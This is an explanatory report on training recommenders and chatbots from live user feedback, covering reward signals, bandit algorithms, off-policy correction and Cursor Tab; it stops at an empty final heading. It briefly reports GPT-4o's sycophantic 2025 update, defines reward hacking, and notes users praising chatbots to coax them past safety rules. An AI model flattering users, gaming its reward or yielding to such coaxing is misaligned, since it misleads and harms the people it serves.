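# Reinforcement learning from live user feedback: how it works and how it fails

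## What is reinforcement learning from live user feedback?

Reinforcement learning from live user feedback trains software on how its users respond to it. A program shows a person something (a news story, a video, a line of code, a chatbot's reply), and the person clicks, watches, accepts, answers or leaves. The developer turns that reaction into a numerical score, then adjusts the program to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some recommender systems, online shops, coding assistants and chatbots use a version of this cycle, called a live feedback loop.

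The homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news portal, adopted such a loop for its logged-in readers in early 2016. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the system. When a reader opened the page, the software had a few facts about them (age, location, the topics of stories they had clicked on before) and a list of articles from the editors. It chose one article for the top slot. About a third of the time it chose at random, to learn about articles it would otherwise have passed over. It then waited ten minutes and recorded a 1 if the reader clicked and a 0 if they didn't. Every five minutes the system sent a new model to the servers, which made the next readers slightly more likely to see the kinds of articles that people like them had been clicking on.

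The MSN example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The rule that picks an article for a given reader is the *policy*; in a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself and its output is a reply. The number is the *reward*, and it is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. MSN presumably wanted readers to find the page worth returning to, and used clicks because a server can count them. *Engagement* is the usual word for how much people use a product, whether measured by clicks, time, messages or return visits. Because the software received a reward only for the article it had shown, and no information about the others, it was a *contextual bandit*, a simple kind of reinforcement learner. Developers save versions of the model as they go, and each saved version is a *checkpoint*, which they can deploy, or return to if the next one turns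 out worse. They check this with an *A/B test*, in which they assign users at random to the old or new version and compare what the two groups do.

For a system that acts once and then collects its reward, training tries to raise this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(s,a)]$$

Here $s$ is the situation a user brings, $a$ is the output, $R$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. $J$ is the average reward. The subscript shows that the average is over outputs the *current* policy would choose. Data from the current version is called *on-policy* and data from any other version *off-policy*, so each update makes the data collected before it off-policy. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that this is why they have to get each new checkpoint of Cursor Tab, a code-completion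 tool, to users quickly. Developers can also reweight off-policy data to correct for the mismatch. But Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), who built a recommender for YouTube, warn in *Online Matching* that the correction can get very noisy for new videos that few people have watched.

### Annotators and click predictors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a different and better-known way to train chatbots. A company pays annotators to compare answers under written guidelines, then uses their comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. In the standard version, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that an annotator would prefer the first to the second. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, using the reward model to score millions of answers that no annotator reads.

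Reinforcement learning from live feedback can also use a reward model, but the model predicts the reactions of users rather than annotators. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), from Meta, argues for this change because expert annotators follow guidelines, and their judgements may not reflect the priorities of everyday users. It also lists the drawbacks of user feedback, which is sparse, often only a yes or no (such as an emoji reaction), and sometimes adversarial. The researcher Nathan Lambert had described the same tradeoff in Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* (2022), where he wrote that ordinary use produces more feedback than paid annotators do, but of lower quality. Many systems combine the two. For Meta's character chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, took the main reward from trained annotators because user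 signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

A recommender that only predicts clicks is less similar to reinforcement learning than it looks. It learns from past logs how likely a given person is to click on a given item, and the site shows the items with the highest predictions. Agarwal and colleagues explain that if a program labels a photo "cat" and the true label is "dog", the true label shows how good every possible answer would have been, whereas a click on a sports story doesn't show whether the reader would have clicked on a politics story they never saw. A system that learns only from its own past choices therefore tends to confirm them, however much data it collects, so a bandit has to try alternatives on purpose. Cursor Tab shows another difference. Its developers could have trained a separate model to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, and hidden the rest.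 Instead, they trained the model that makes the suggestions to hold back those that programmers were unlikely to accept.

The distinction is less clear in practice. A click predictor that a company keeps retraining on users' reactions to its recommendations is also part of a live feedback loop, and it may well push a feed in the same direction as a reinforcement learner. Yi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most deep-learning recommenders still worked this way, learning in batches from users' past behaviour.

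### How live is live?

Developers call feedback loops "real time" whether they take minutes or a day. The table orders eight systems by how long a user's reaction takes to change what the system does. Four of them have not yet appeared in this report. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) presents ByteDance's recommendation system. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) covers the product pages of the American retailer Target, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes ChatGPT's update process.

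| System | Feedback | Time from reaction to changed system | Kind of loop | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN homepage | Clicks | Minutes | Contextual bandit | Agarwal and colleagues |
| ByteDance's Monolith | Clicks, likes and other actions | Minutes | Live training of a prediction model | Liu and colleagues |
| YouTube's Online Matching | Several engagement and satisfaction signals | 45 minutes (median) | Contextual bandit | Yi and colleagues |
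| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | Reinforcement learning | Jackson and colleagues |
| Cursor's Composer | Users' responses to its work | About 5 hours | Reinforcement learning | Jackson and colleagues |
| Target product pages | Clicks on rows of recommendations | About a day | Contextual bandit with daily retraining | Rath and colleagues |
| Meta's character chatbots | Mainly annotators' rankings, with user signals as an extra | About a month | Reinforcement learning in successive versions | Nie and colleagues |
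| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Stored thumbs ratings, among other signals | Months | Reinforcement learning in successive versions | OpenAI |

MSN's loop is fast enough to be called live. Agarwal and colleagues found that, with batching switched off, it took about seven seconds from submitting an event to receiving a model that had learned from it. Most of the remaining delay was deliberate. The system held every result back for the same ten minutes so that articles that draw fast clicks would gain no advantage over slower ones. Most of YouTube's 45-minute delay comes from waiting for the viewer to watch the video and grouping the viewer's actions into a session. Speed mattered there because the system was trying out newly uploaded videos and needed to drop the bad ones. When Yi and colleagues added a delay of 20 minutes, the total reward from those videos fell by 12%, and with 40 minutes it fell by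 23%.

Other products can update their models less often. Microsoft also sold a bandit service called Personalizer, which is set to retire in October 2026. Microsoft's *Configure Personalizer learning loop* recommended updating the model every hour for most uses. It reserved 15-minute updates for content such as live news and viral posts, and one-minute updates for demos and debugging.

The term "real time" is most misleading for Target. Its page chooses a layout within 25 milliseconds for 95% of requests, but the model behind the choice retrains once a day. Monolith learns within minutes, but it learns to predict users' actions without deliberately trying alternatives, so it is live but not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. Cursor's two language models are live and use reinforcement learning, since they learn by reinforcement from users' reactions on the same day.

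Meta's and OpenAI's chatbots belong in the table only if "live" is read loosely. Meta deployed eight new versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in the April 2025 update it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward alongside several others. These are still loops, because users' reactions to one version help shape a later one, but any problems develop release by release.

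### Why developers want it

The obvious advantage of live user feedback is its volume. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject each suggestion it shows without being paid to do so. The feedback also comes from the product's intended users while they are using it for their own tasks.

That last point matters most for systems that work alongside a person. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the computer is much easier to simulate than its user. Simulating the user introduces errors into training that learning from real users avoids.

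In chat, a user's follow-up message may reveal that the last answer was wrong or ignored an instruction, as *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) observes, but it comes with no label or score. The method in that paper works without one by comparing what the model originally did with what it would have done in hindsight. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), however, the dominant practice is still to train a model on human annotations or in simulated environments, then deploy it with no further learning from its use.

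The labels are free to the company, but a system that tries alternatives on purpose will sometimes show people worse things than it could have. For this reason, Yi and colleagues limited experimenting to at most 2% of traffic in their search for good new videos.

### Should a deployed system keep learning?

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) turns these attractions into a general argument against what it calls train-then-fix. Under this practice, developers train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has fallen further than they can tolerate, so performance over time follows a sawtooth pattern. This is fine for checkers, because a program has already solved the game and has nothing left to learn. But most deployed systems face a world too complicated for the model to represent, or for any finite training phase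 to cover. The paper uses the term "measurable deployment" for cases where a system in such a world keeps receiving a reward after launch, and argues that the best system in those cases never stops learning.

They give four reasons why the world keeps changing. The system's own actions change it, as when a recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like. It also changes by itself, with seasons, markets and worn-out hardware. The people in charge revise their goals. And situations arise that no training set contained. As evidence, they point to Cursor Tab and to Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with a system that updates itself from live outcomes. Lyft credits the system with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. These cases show that learning after launch can help, but they are weaker evidence that it should never stop. The comparison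 for Cursor Tab is between a new model and the previous one, and a single round of training on live data might have produced much of the same gain.

One objection is that companies already retrain on a schedule. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining counts as continual learning if the system triggers it itself, so the disagreement is over whether the engineers or the learner decides when and how to update. Another objection is that a frozen policy is safer because developers can test it exhaustively before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. That seems right, but it only shows that freezing a policy has drawbacks. They themselves advise keeping a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

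Behdin and colleagues' argument depends on the reward, so they limit it to deployments where an evaluative signal "exists and can be trusted". They name click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback that many companies leave unused. A click log does record clicks reliably, but the argument also requires that more clicks mean a better product.

A recommender that can change what its users like can raise its reward by doing so. And if the goals behind a reward change while the formula stays the same, the change won't show up in the incoming numbers, so someone outside the feedback loop has to notice it.

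### Behaviour, stated preference and welfare

What users do, what they say they want, and what is good for them can all differ. If someone is still watching short videos at one in the morning, their behaviour suggests they want another video, but if surveyed, they may say they would rather have stopped at eleven. They may need the sleep, or the videos may be helping them through a lonely week, and we can't tell which from the log or the survey. Surveys aren't always a better guide than behaviour, since people also ask for things they never use.

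Clicks, watch time and accepted suggestions measure behaviour. Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices come closer to stated preference, although a thumbs-up applies only to one answer at one moment. Developers can't log welfare, so they have to infer it. MSN's team checked that visits per reader and session length held steady or improved while clicks rose, and took this as a sign that clicks matched the site's longer-term goals. This was a sensible check, but visits and session length also measure behaviour rather than welfare.

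How far apart the three are probably depends on the product. A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion often finds out when the code fails, but someone whose chatbot agrees with a bad plan may not find out for years. The best-known example is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it partly for that reason. Within days, the company was withdrawing the model, which flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction over months is still a proxy, but measuring it over that period gives people time to notice how the flattery harmed them.

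## How is user behaviour turned into a reward?

A developer has to compute the reward from events that a server can record, such as a click, a heart reaction or a deleted line of code. These events differ widely in how often they happen and how soon they follow the output, and nearly all of them can happen for reasons unrelated to its quality.

*Yambda-5B* (Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) describes about eleven months of logs from a million users of Yandex Music, a streaming service. The logs contain 4.65 billion listens, 89 million likes and 11.6 million dislikes, or one like for every 52 listens and one dislike for every 400. Ratings are even rarer in chat. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers using an in-house coding chatbot, who pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. When the researchers had a language model label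 the mood of the developers' messages, about 8% of turns showed some praise or annoyance.

| Signal | How common | How late | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Common where there is something to click | Seconds to minutes | A prominent position, a misleading headline |
| Watch or listening time | Every view | When the person stops | A long video, music left on in the background |
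| Emoji or thumbs rating | 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get a Love reaction (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*); 0.6% of turns get a thumb in Google's coding chat (Nam and colleagues) | Usually seconds | The user's mood, a friendly goodbye |
| Replying at all | Two-thirds of conversations in Google's coding chat (Nam and colleagues) | Minutes | The answer failed and the user is trying again |
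| Wording of the next message | About 8% of turns show a mood (Nam and colleagues) | Minutes | Stress, or a correct answer the user misunderstood |
| Whether an edit survives | Every edit | Within an hour for most of Composer's feedback (Jackson and colleagues) | Nobody read the code, or the plan changed |
| Purchase | Rare | Minutes to weeks | A discount, or a decision made beforehand |
| Returning | One value per person, not per output | Days to weeks | Habit, a holiday, an employer's choice of tool |

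Users' replies are especially hard to interpret. In the Google study, conversations with a negative mood lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Rewarding a model for longer conversations would therefore partly reward it for failing.

Whether a user returns is closer to what a company wants, but the company finds out late and can't tell which answer drove a user away. Meta's researchers also found that returns were much harder to predict from individual replies than emoji reactions were. Mood is a weak substitute, as its correlation with whether a Google developer came back over the following four weeks was 0.15.

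The interface also limits the choice of signal. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two layouts in the Chinese video app Kuaishou. One shows thumbnails, so a click is good evidence of interest. The other plays each video automatically, so there is no click to record and viewing time has to be used instead.

### What a rare signal costs

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot draws more reactions than the old one. A common rule of thumb for the number of responses it needs in each arm of an A/B test is

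$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the base rate of reactions and $d$ is the difference to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of $2(1.96+0.84)^2$, and it gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none.

If 0.1% of responses draw a reaction, a 10% relative lift raises the rate to 0.11%, so $d = 0.0001$ and $n$ is about 1.6 million. If 5% draw a reaction, the same lift gives $d = 0.005$ and $n$ is about 30,000. The team needs roughly 1,500 to 1,600 reactions per arm in both cases, but collecting them takes about fifty times as many responses at the lower rate.

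Meta's test of its Love-reaction model had a million prompts in each arm and a base rate of 0.1%. One version's 9.7% lift was barely significant (p = 0.034), and a test of that size would miss a real 10% lift about 40% of the time. This calculation assumes that responses are independent, but several responses to the same person aren't, so a real test needs more responses.

The Google figures show why it is tempting to use mood labels instead of thumbs ratings. At the rate those 372 developers used the chatbot, it would take about nine weeks to detect a 10% change in the share of turns that show a mood, and two and a half years to detect the same change in thumbs ratings. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of mood labels, since they matched human judgement in only 75% of the cases that the researchers checked.

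Training has the same problem. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's reward is noisy enough to need large batches even when all the data is on-policy. A team that wants a new checkpoint every few hours will therefore lean towards signals that nearly every output produces, and these tend to be shallow. The formula doesn't include whether a signal matters, so a 10% rise in clicks is equally easy to detect whether or not readers were glad they clicked.

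A reward model partly solves the problem of rare feedback. Meta trained one on past Love reactions and could then score any reply, including the 99.9% that nobody had reacted to. But training on these scores also rewards replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### How the signals mislead

Like MSN's clicks, other recommenders' logs hold no reactions to items that the system never showed. In the Yandex logs, 49% of listens came from the service's own recommendations. To fill this gap, Gao and colleagues inserted random videos into Kuaishou's feeds for two weeks without telling viewers. They collected 1.2 million views of random videos, alongside 322 million ordinary views. The random views show how people respond to videos that the recommender would not have picked for them, but they cover only 7,583 videos.

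Position has a similar effect on a smaller scale. An item's click rate is roughly the chance that people look at its slot multiplied by the chance that they click after looking. Suppose two articles would each get clicks from 10% of the readers who notice them. If 80% of readers look at the top slot and 20% look at the fifth, the article in the top slot gets clicks from 8% of readers and the one in the fifth gets clicks from 2%. The team can correct for this by dividing each click rate by the chance that readers look at the slot, but it usually has to shuffle the order for some readers to estimate that chance.

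Rewarding watch time favours long videos, because viewers can spend more time on them. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) found that Kuaishou's feed drifted towards longer videos over eleven months as the platform pursued watch time. Each shift also put more long videos into the next round of training data. In the experiments in *DVR* (2022), models that ranked videos by predicted watch time recommended almost no short ones, and had learned little beyond the link between a video's length and its watch time. Even a full play can be very weak evidence that a user liked something. *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders* (2021) points out that a song played to the end may have been on in the background.

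People who rate also differ from people who don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that users choose whether to press the thumbs buttons and may rate unusual conversations. About three-quarters of their ratings in late 2024 were positive. In the Google chats, annoyed messages outnumbered appreciative ones by about seven to one. The products differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but I doubt a team would reach the same view of its product from both kinds of data.

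Praise can also be a bad sign. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read the requests that led to praise on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Many came from users who were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. Many other people give no explicit verdict. In a month of Kuaishou data analysed in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on any video.

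### Correcting watch time for length

OneRec-V2, Kuaishou's recommender, is a live system that learns by reinforcement from viewers' reactions. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the team explains that it built the reward on playing time because this is the densest signal in the app and closely tracks the time people spend there. To remove the effect of length, the team compares each viewing with the same person's earlier viewings of similarly long videos:

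$$q_i = \frac{|\{p_j \in P_{u,b} : p_j \le p_i\}|}{|P_{u,b}|}$$

Here $p_i$ is how long user $u$ played video $i$, and $P_{u,b}$ is the set of that user's past playing times for videos in the same length band $b$. If someone plays a 40-second video for 30 seconds, and played 18 of their last 20 videos of about that length for 30 seconds or less, the score is 0.9. In each training batch, videos with scores in the top quarter get a reward of +1, videos the viewer explicitly rejected get −1, and the rest get 0.

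This handles the length problem well, but it can't distinguish between two similar videos that someone watched to the end. *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) makes this objection to earlier corrections of the same type, and shows that viewers who finish a video vary in how often they then give explicit feedback. Negative rewards are also rare. If people still reject videos as rarely as they did in 2022, most viewers give none in a month.

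The team A/B tested three rewards: a reward model that blends several objectives, the playing-time score taken directly from users, and a hybrid of the two. The table gives the percentage change from OneRec-V1, the previous system, in Kuaishou's main app and its Lite app.

| Metric | Main: reward model | Main: user signals | Main: hybrid | Lite: reward model | Lite: user signals | Lite: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
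| Time in app | +0.27 | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Watch time | +0.54 | +0.61 | +0.12 | +0.50 | +0.17 | −0.40 |
| Video views | +0.51 | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.46 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| Likes | +6.55 | +2.44 | +7.01 | +7.80 | +4.01 | +6.27 |
| Follows | +7.27 | +2.01 | +8.46 | +12.24 | +4.42 | +11.71 |
| Comments | +15.47 | +0.94 | +8.76 | +11.28 | +3.96 | +7.00 |
| Saves | +1.86 | +1.40 | +9.74 | +4.47 | +1.73 | +3.50 |
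| Shares | +12.02 | +0.80 | +5.27 | +15.92 | +7.70 | +6.67 |

All three versions also had a new model architecture, so the differences between columns are more informative than the gains themselves. Direct user signals did best on time in the app, which the team treats as the most important metric, but only by a few hundredths of a percentage point. The reward model did far better on comments and shares. The team's explanation is that each reward increased the behaviours it was built from.

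The team also argues that direct signals avoid reward hacking, in which a system earns the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Direct signals do remove one source of it, errors in the reward model, but playing time is still a proxy, so reward hacking remains possible.

The version Kuaishou deployed used only direct signals. In a week-long test, it raised time spent by 0.47% in the main app and 0.74% in Lite. But in a separate test group where OneRec-V2 handled every request, views of new videos with little history fell by 45% and 37%. Fewer views mean less feedback on those videos, which could make the exposure problem worse.

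### Learning from the next message

Text gives more detail than playing time. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. The researchers, working at Meta, used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages were further attempts at a request that included feedback, such as a correction or a demand for more detail, and only 1.25% were praise. The first figure is much higher than Google's 8% because a user can ask for a change without sounding annoyed.

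The method has two variants. In the first, a model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite the disappointing answer, and training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The second is for requests with no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them against a summary of the user's preferences based on past conversations, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the training pair.

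Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Before this training, the model won 32.5% of comparisons, and after training on user-guided rewrites it won 52%. A control version trained on rewrites made without user feedback won 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 points gained did not depend on user feedback. Filtering mattered even more, since the gain shrank from about 23 points to 2.5 when the researchers stopped using reward models to discard poor examples.

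The model was trained on stored conversations, with no live feedback loop. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the training data with Llama's, so the users' complaints were attached to text those users had never seen.

Liu, Zhang and Choi, however, found that using the content of feedback helped on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex ones. The evaluation may be part of the problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an AI judge preferred answers revised without the user's feedback in most settings, even though they fixed the user's problem less often. If that holds more widely, o3 may have undervalued the feedback in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and their filter may have discarded some rewrites that users would have wanted.

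### Stretching one reaction over several attempts

Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for hours between check-ins, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user would judge finished work. A user who has just judged one report is unlikely to grade seven more versions of it. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a way for the agent to practise on the same task without those extra grades.

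One system saves a copy of the workspace before the agent starts. The agent does the task once, and the user gives it one score and a written comment. Later, when the computer is free, the agent makes seven more attempts in copies of the original workspace. A frozen copy of the starting model uses the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback to write a marking scheme, then grades the new attempts with it. Training favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

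The model's grades tend to be too generous, but subtracting the group's average grade removes any bias that the whole group shares. Each grade is $\hat r_k = R_k + b + e_k$, where $R_k$ is the attempt's true quality, $b$ is the shared bias and $e_k$ is an individual error. If no individual error is larger than $\epsilon$, the attempt with the highest grade is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the true best. Extra attempts are therefore worthwhile when they produce something better by more than $2\epsilon$.

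On a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks, the method raised a small Gemma model's average score by 10.7 points over the same model without learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the single attempt raised it by 5.6. On 2,000 office tasks, the method raised the score by 4.5 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.4.

The users in these experiments were simulated by a language model with a hidden marking scheme, which makes them more consistent than real people. Tan and colleagues also tested worse feedback, in a short run of 20 training steps. Even when 80% of the feedback was misleading, the method beat a version whose marking scheme came from the task description alone. This suggests that the method tolerates bad feedback, but also that much of its benefit comes from having a first attempt to examine, and less from what the user thought of it.

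## How does the reward change the system?

An algorithm uses the reward to change what the system does next. The choice of algorithm depends largely on how many outputs the system can produce. A news page with twenty candidate articles can keep a reward estimate for each one. A chatbot has too many possible replies for that, so training has to change the probabilities the model assigns to them.

### Exploring and exploiting

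Bandit algorithms are named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can *exploit*, by playing the one with the best record so far, or *explore*, by trying the others.

A learner that only exploits can go wrong early and never recover. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and a learner that starts out expecting 50% from each. If it tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, it rates that option above the other two and keeps choosing it. Its estimate for that option settles near 70%, which is still higher than the 50% it expects from the options it has never tried.

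A crude fix, called ε-greedy, is to choose an option at random a small share of the time. This wastes trials, because it tests options that have already done badly as often as options with almost no record. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, an algorithm that explores where it is most uncertain, and tested it on data from Yahoo's front page.

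When a visitor arrives, LinUCB describes them with a short list of numbers, $x$. Yahoo's list had six: how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers, plus a constant. For each article $a$, the algorithm predicts this visitor's chance of clicking from the reactions of earlier visitors who saw that article. It adds a bonus for uncertainty, shows the article with the highest total, and updates that article's record with the result. The total is

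$$\text{score}_a = x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top M_a^{-1}x}$$

Here $\hat\theta_a$ is a set of weights fitted to past clicks, and $M_a$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $xx^\top$ over everyone who has seen the article. The square root measures uncertainty. It is large when few similar people have seen the article, and $\alpha$ sets how much it counts.

Suppose the algorithm ignores visitors' traits, so that $x$ is 1. The prediction is then clicks divided by (views + 1), and the bonus is $\alpha$ divided by the square root of (views + 1). With $\alpha = 0.5$, an article with 10 clicks from 99 views scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A new article with no clicks from 3 views scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the algorithm shows the new one. If the next eight visitors don't click it, its score drops to 0.144 and the algorithm switches back to the older article.

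Li and colleagues compared algorithms on about 36 million visits from a week in May 2009, for which Yahoo had picked the articles at random. LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy algorithm that treated all visitors alike. Most of that gain came from personalisation, since ε-greedy with the same visitor data gained 10.8%. Directed exploration mattered more when data was scarce. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the visits, a version of LinUCB that shares information between articles gained 20.1%, against 8.8% for its ε-greedy counterpart. During tuning, clicks among the visitors used for learning fell if the algorithms explored too little and missed good articles, or explored too much and kept showing bad ones.

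Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for medical trials, explores through random draws instead of a bonus. For each option, the algorithm keeps a distribution of plausible success rates. With yes-or-no rewards and no prior knowledge, this is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. At each step, the algorithm draws one rate from each option's distribution, chooses the option with the highest draw, and uses the resulting reward to update that option's distribution.

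In Russo and colleagues' illustration, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third only twice in five. Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best of the three, given the evidence so far. It therefore chooses the first option about 82% of the time, the barely tested third option 18%, and the second almost never. A greedy learner would never try the third option, and ε-greedy would divide its experiments evenly among the options, including the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first.

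### Correcting for who saw what

All of these methods produce logs in which different people saw different things, so raw click rates can mislead. Suppose a site has two headlines and 1,000 visitors. The 500 who are sports fans see headline A 90% of the time, and the other 500 see it 10% of the time. The *propensity* is the probability with which the system chose the output it showed.

| Visitors | Headline | Propensity | Views | Clicks | Click rate |
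|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fans | A | 90% | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Sports fans | B | 10% | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Others | A | 10% | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Others | B | 90% | 450 | 18 | 4% |

Headline A got 46 clicks from 500 views (9.2%), and B got 24 from 500 (4.8%). But B has the higher click rate in both groups. A's overall rate is higher only because the site showed it mostly to people who click a lot.

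Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each click by the propensity of the headline shown. A fan's click on A counts as 1/0.9, because 90% of fans saw A, and another visitor's click on A counts as 1/0.1, because only 10% of them did. The estimated click rates if everyone saw the same headline are

$$A: \frac{45/0.9 + 1/0.1}{1000} = 6\% \qquad B: \frac{6/0.1 + 18/0.9}{1000} = 8\%$$

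The site currently gets 70 clicks per thousand visitors. If a team trusted the raw rates and showed everyone A, that number would drop to 60, whereas showing everyone B would raise it to 80.

The same idea can estimate the value of any new policy $\pi$ from an old policy's logs:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{p_i}\, r_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the propensity of the logged output $a_i$, and $r_i$ is the reward it received. Each logged reward counts more if the new policy is more likely than the old one to choose that output.

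*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) explains the method's main weaknesses. One is that the old policy must have had some chance of choosing everything the new one might choose. If fans had only ever seen A, no weighting could show how they felt about B. MSN's random choices help because they keep every article's propensity above zero.

Rare outputs also make the estimate noisy. In the example, one non-fan's click accounts for 10 of the 60 weighted clicks for headline A. If that person hadn't clicked, the estimate would have been 5%, and if one more non-fan had, it would have been 7%. With a propensity of 1%, a single click would count as 100.

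A *doubly robust* estimate reduces this problem. The team trains a model to predict users' reactions and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. The estimate is roughly right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are accurate.

Li and colleagues could use a simpler method because Yahoo had given every article the same chance of being shown. They went through the log one visit at a time and kept only the visits where the new algorithm would have chosen the article Yahoo showed. The resulting estimate is unbiased if visits are independent, but with twenty articles the method discards 95% of the log.

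### Policy gradients and Cursor Tab

A system that writes text or ranks millions of videos needs a method that adjusts a whole model. *Policy gradient* methods do this by letting the model vary its outputs, then making the ones that earned high rewards more likely. To raise the average reward $J$ defined earlier, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

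The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction of parameter change that most increases the probability of output $a$. The reward sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative reward reverses it. Developers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the expected reward in that situation, and call the difference the *advantage*. If two replies earn 10 and 11, the raw rewards reinforce both almost equally, so learning depends on the small difference between two large updates. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 leaves advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, so the first reply becomes less likely and the second more likely. The baseline doesn't change the average update, but without it the updates are much noisier.

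Cursor Tab uses this method to learn when to keep quiet as well as what to suggest. According to Jackson and colleagues, the team wanted to show a suggestion only if the programmer had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

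$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows only suggestions above that threshold. Rewards of $1-t$ and $-t$ set the threshold at any chosen $t$.

The 25% threshold reflects a judgement that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. A team that thought interruptions were worse would set it higher. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, reportedly used a separate filter in 2022 that hid suggestions scoring below 15%. Cursor Tab's model doesn't need to output a probability, because training builds the threshold into its choices. The real reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

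After training in cycles of two hours or less, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. If they had accepted 25% of the old model's suggestions, for example, rejections would have fallen by about 28%.

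A reward of zero for silence leaves a gap in the data, because when the model shows nothing, the log doesn't record whether the programmer would have accepted the suggestion. The model therefore has to keep some randomness in its choices, or there will never be data showing that it has become too cautious.

### Why fresh data matters

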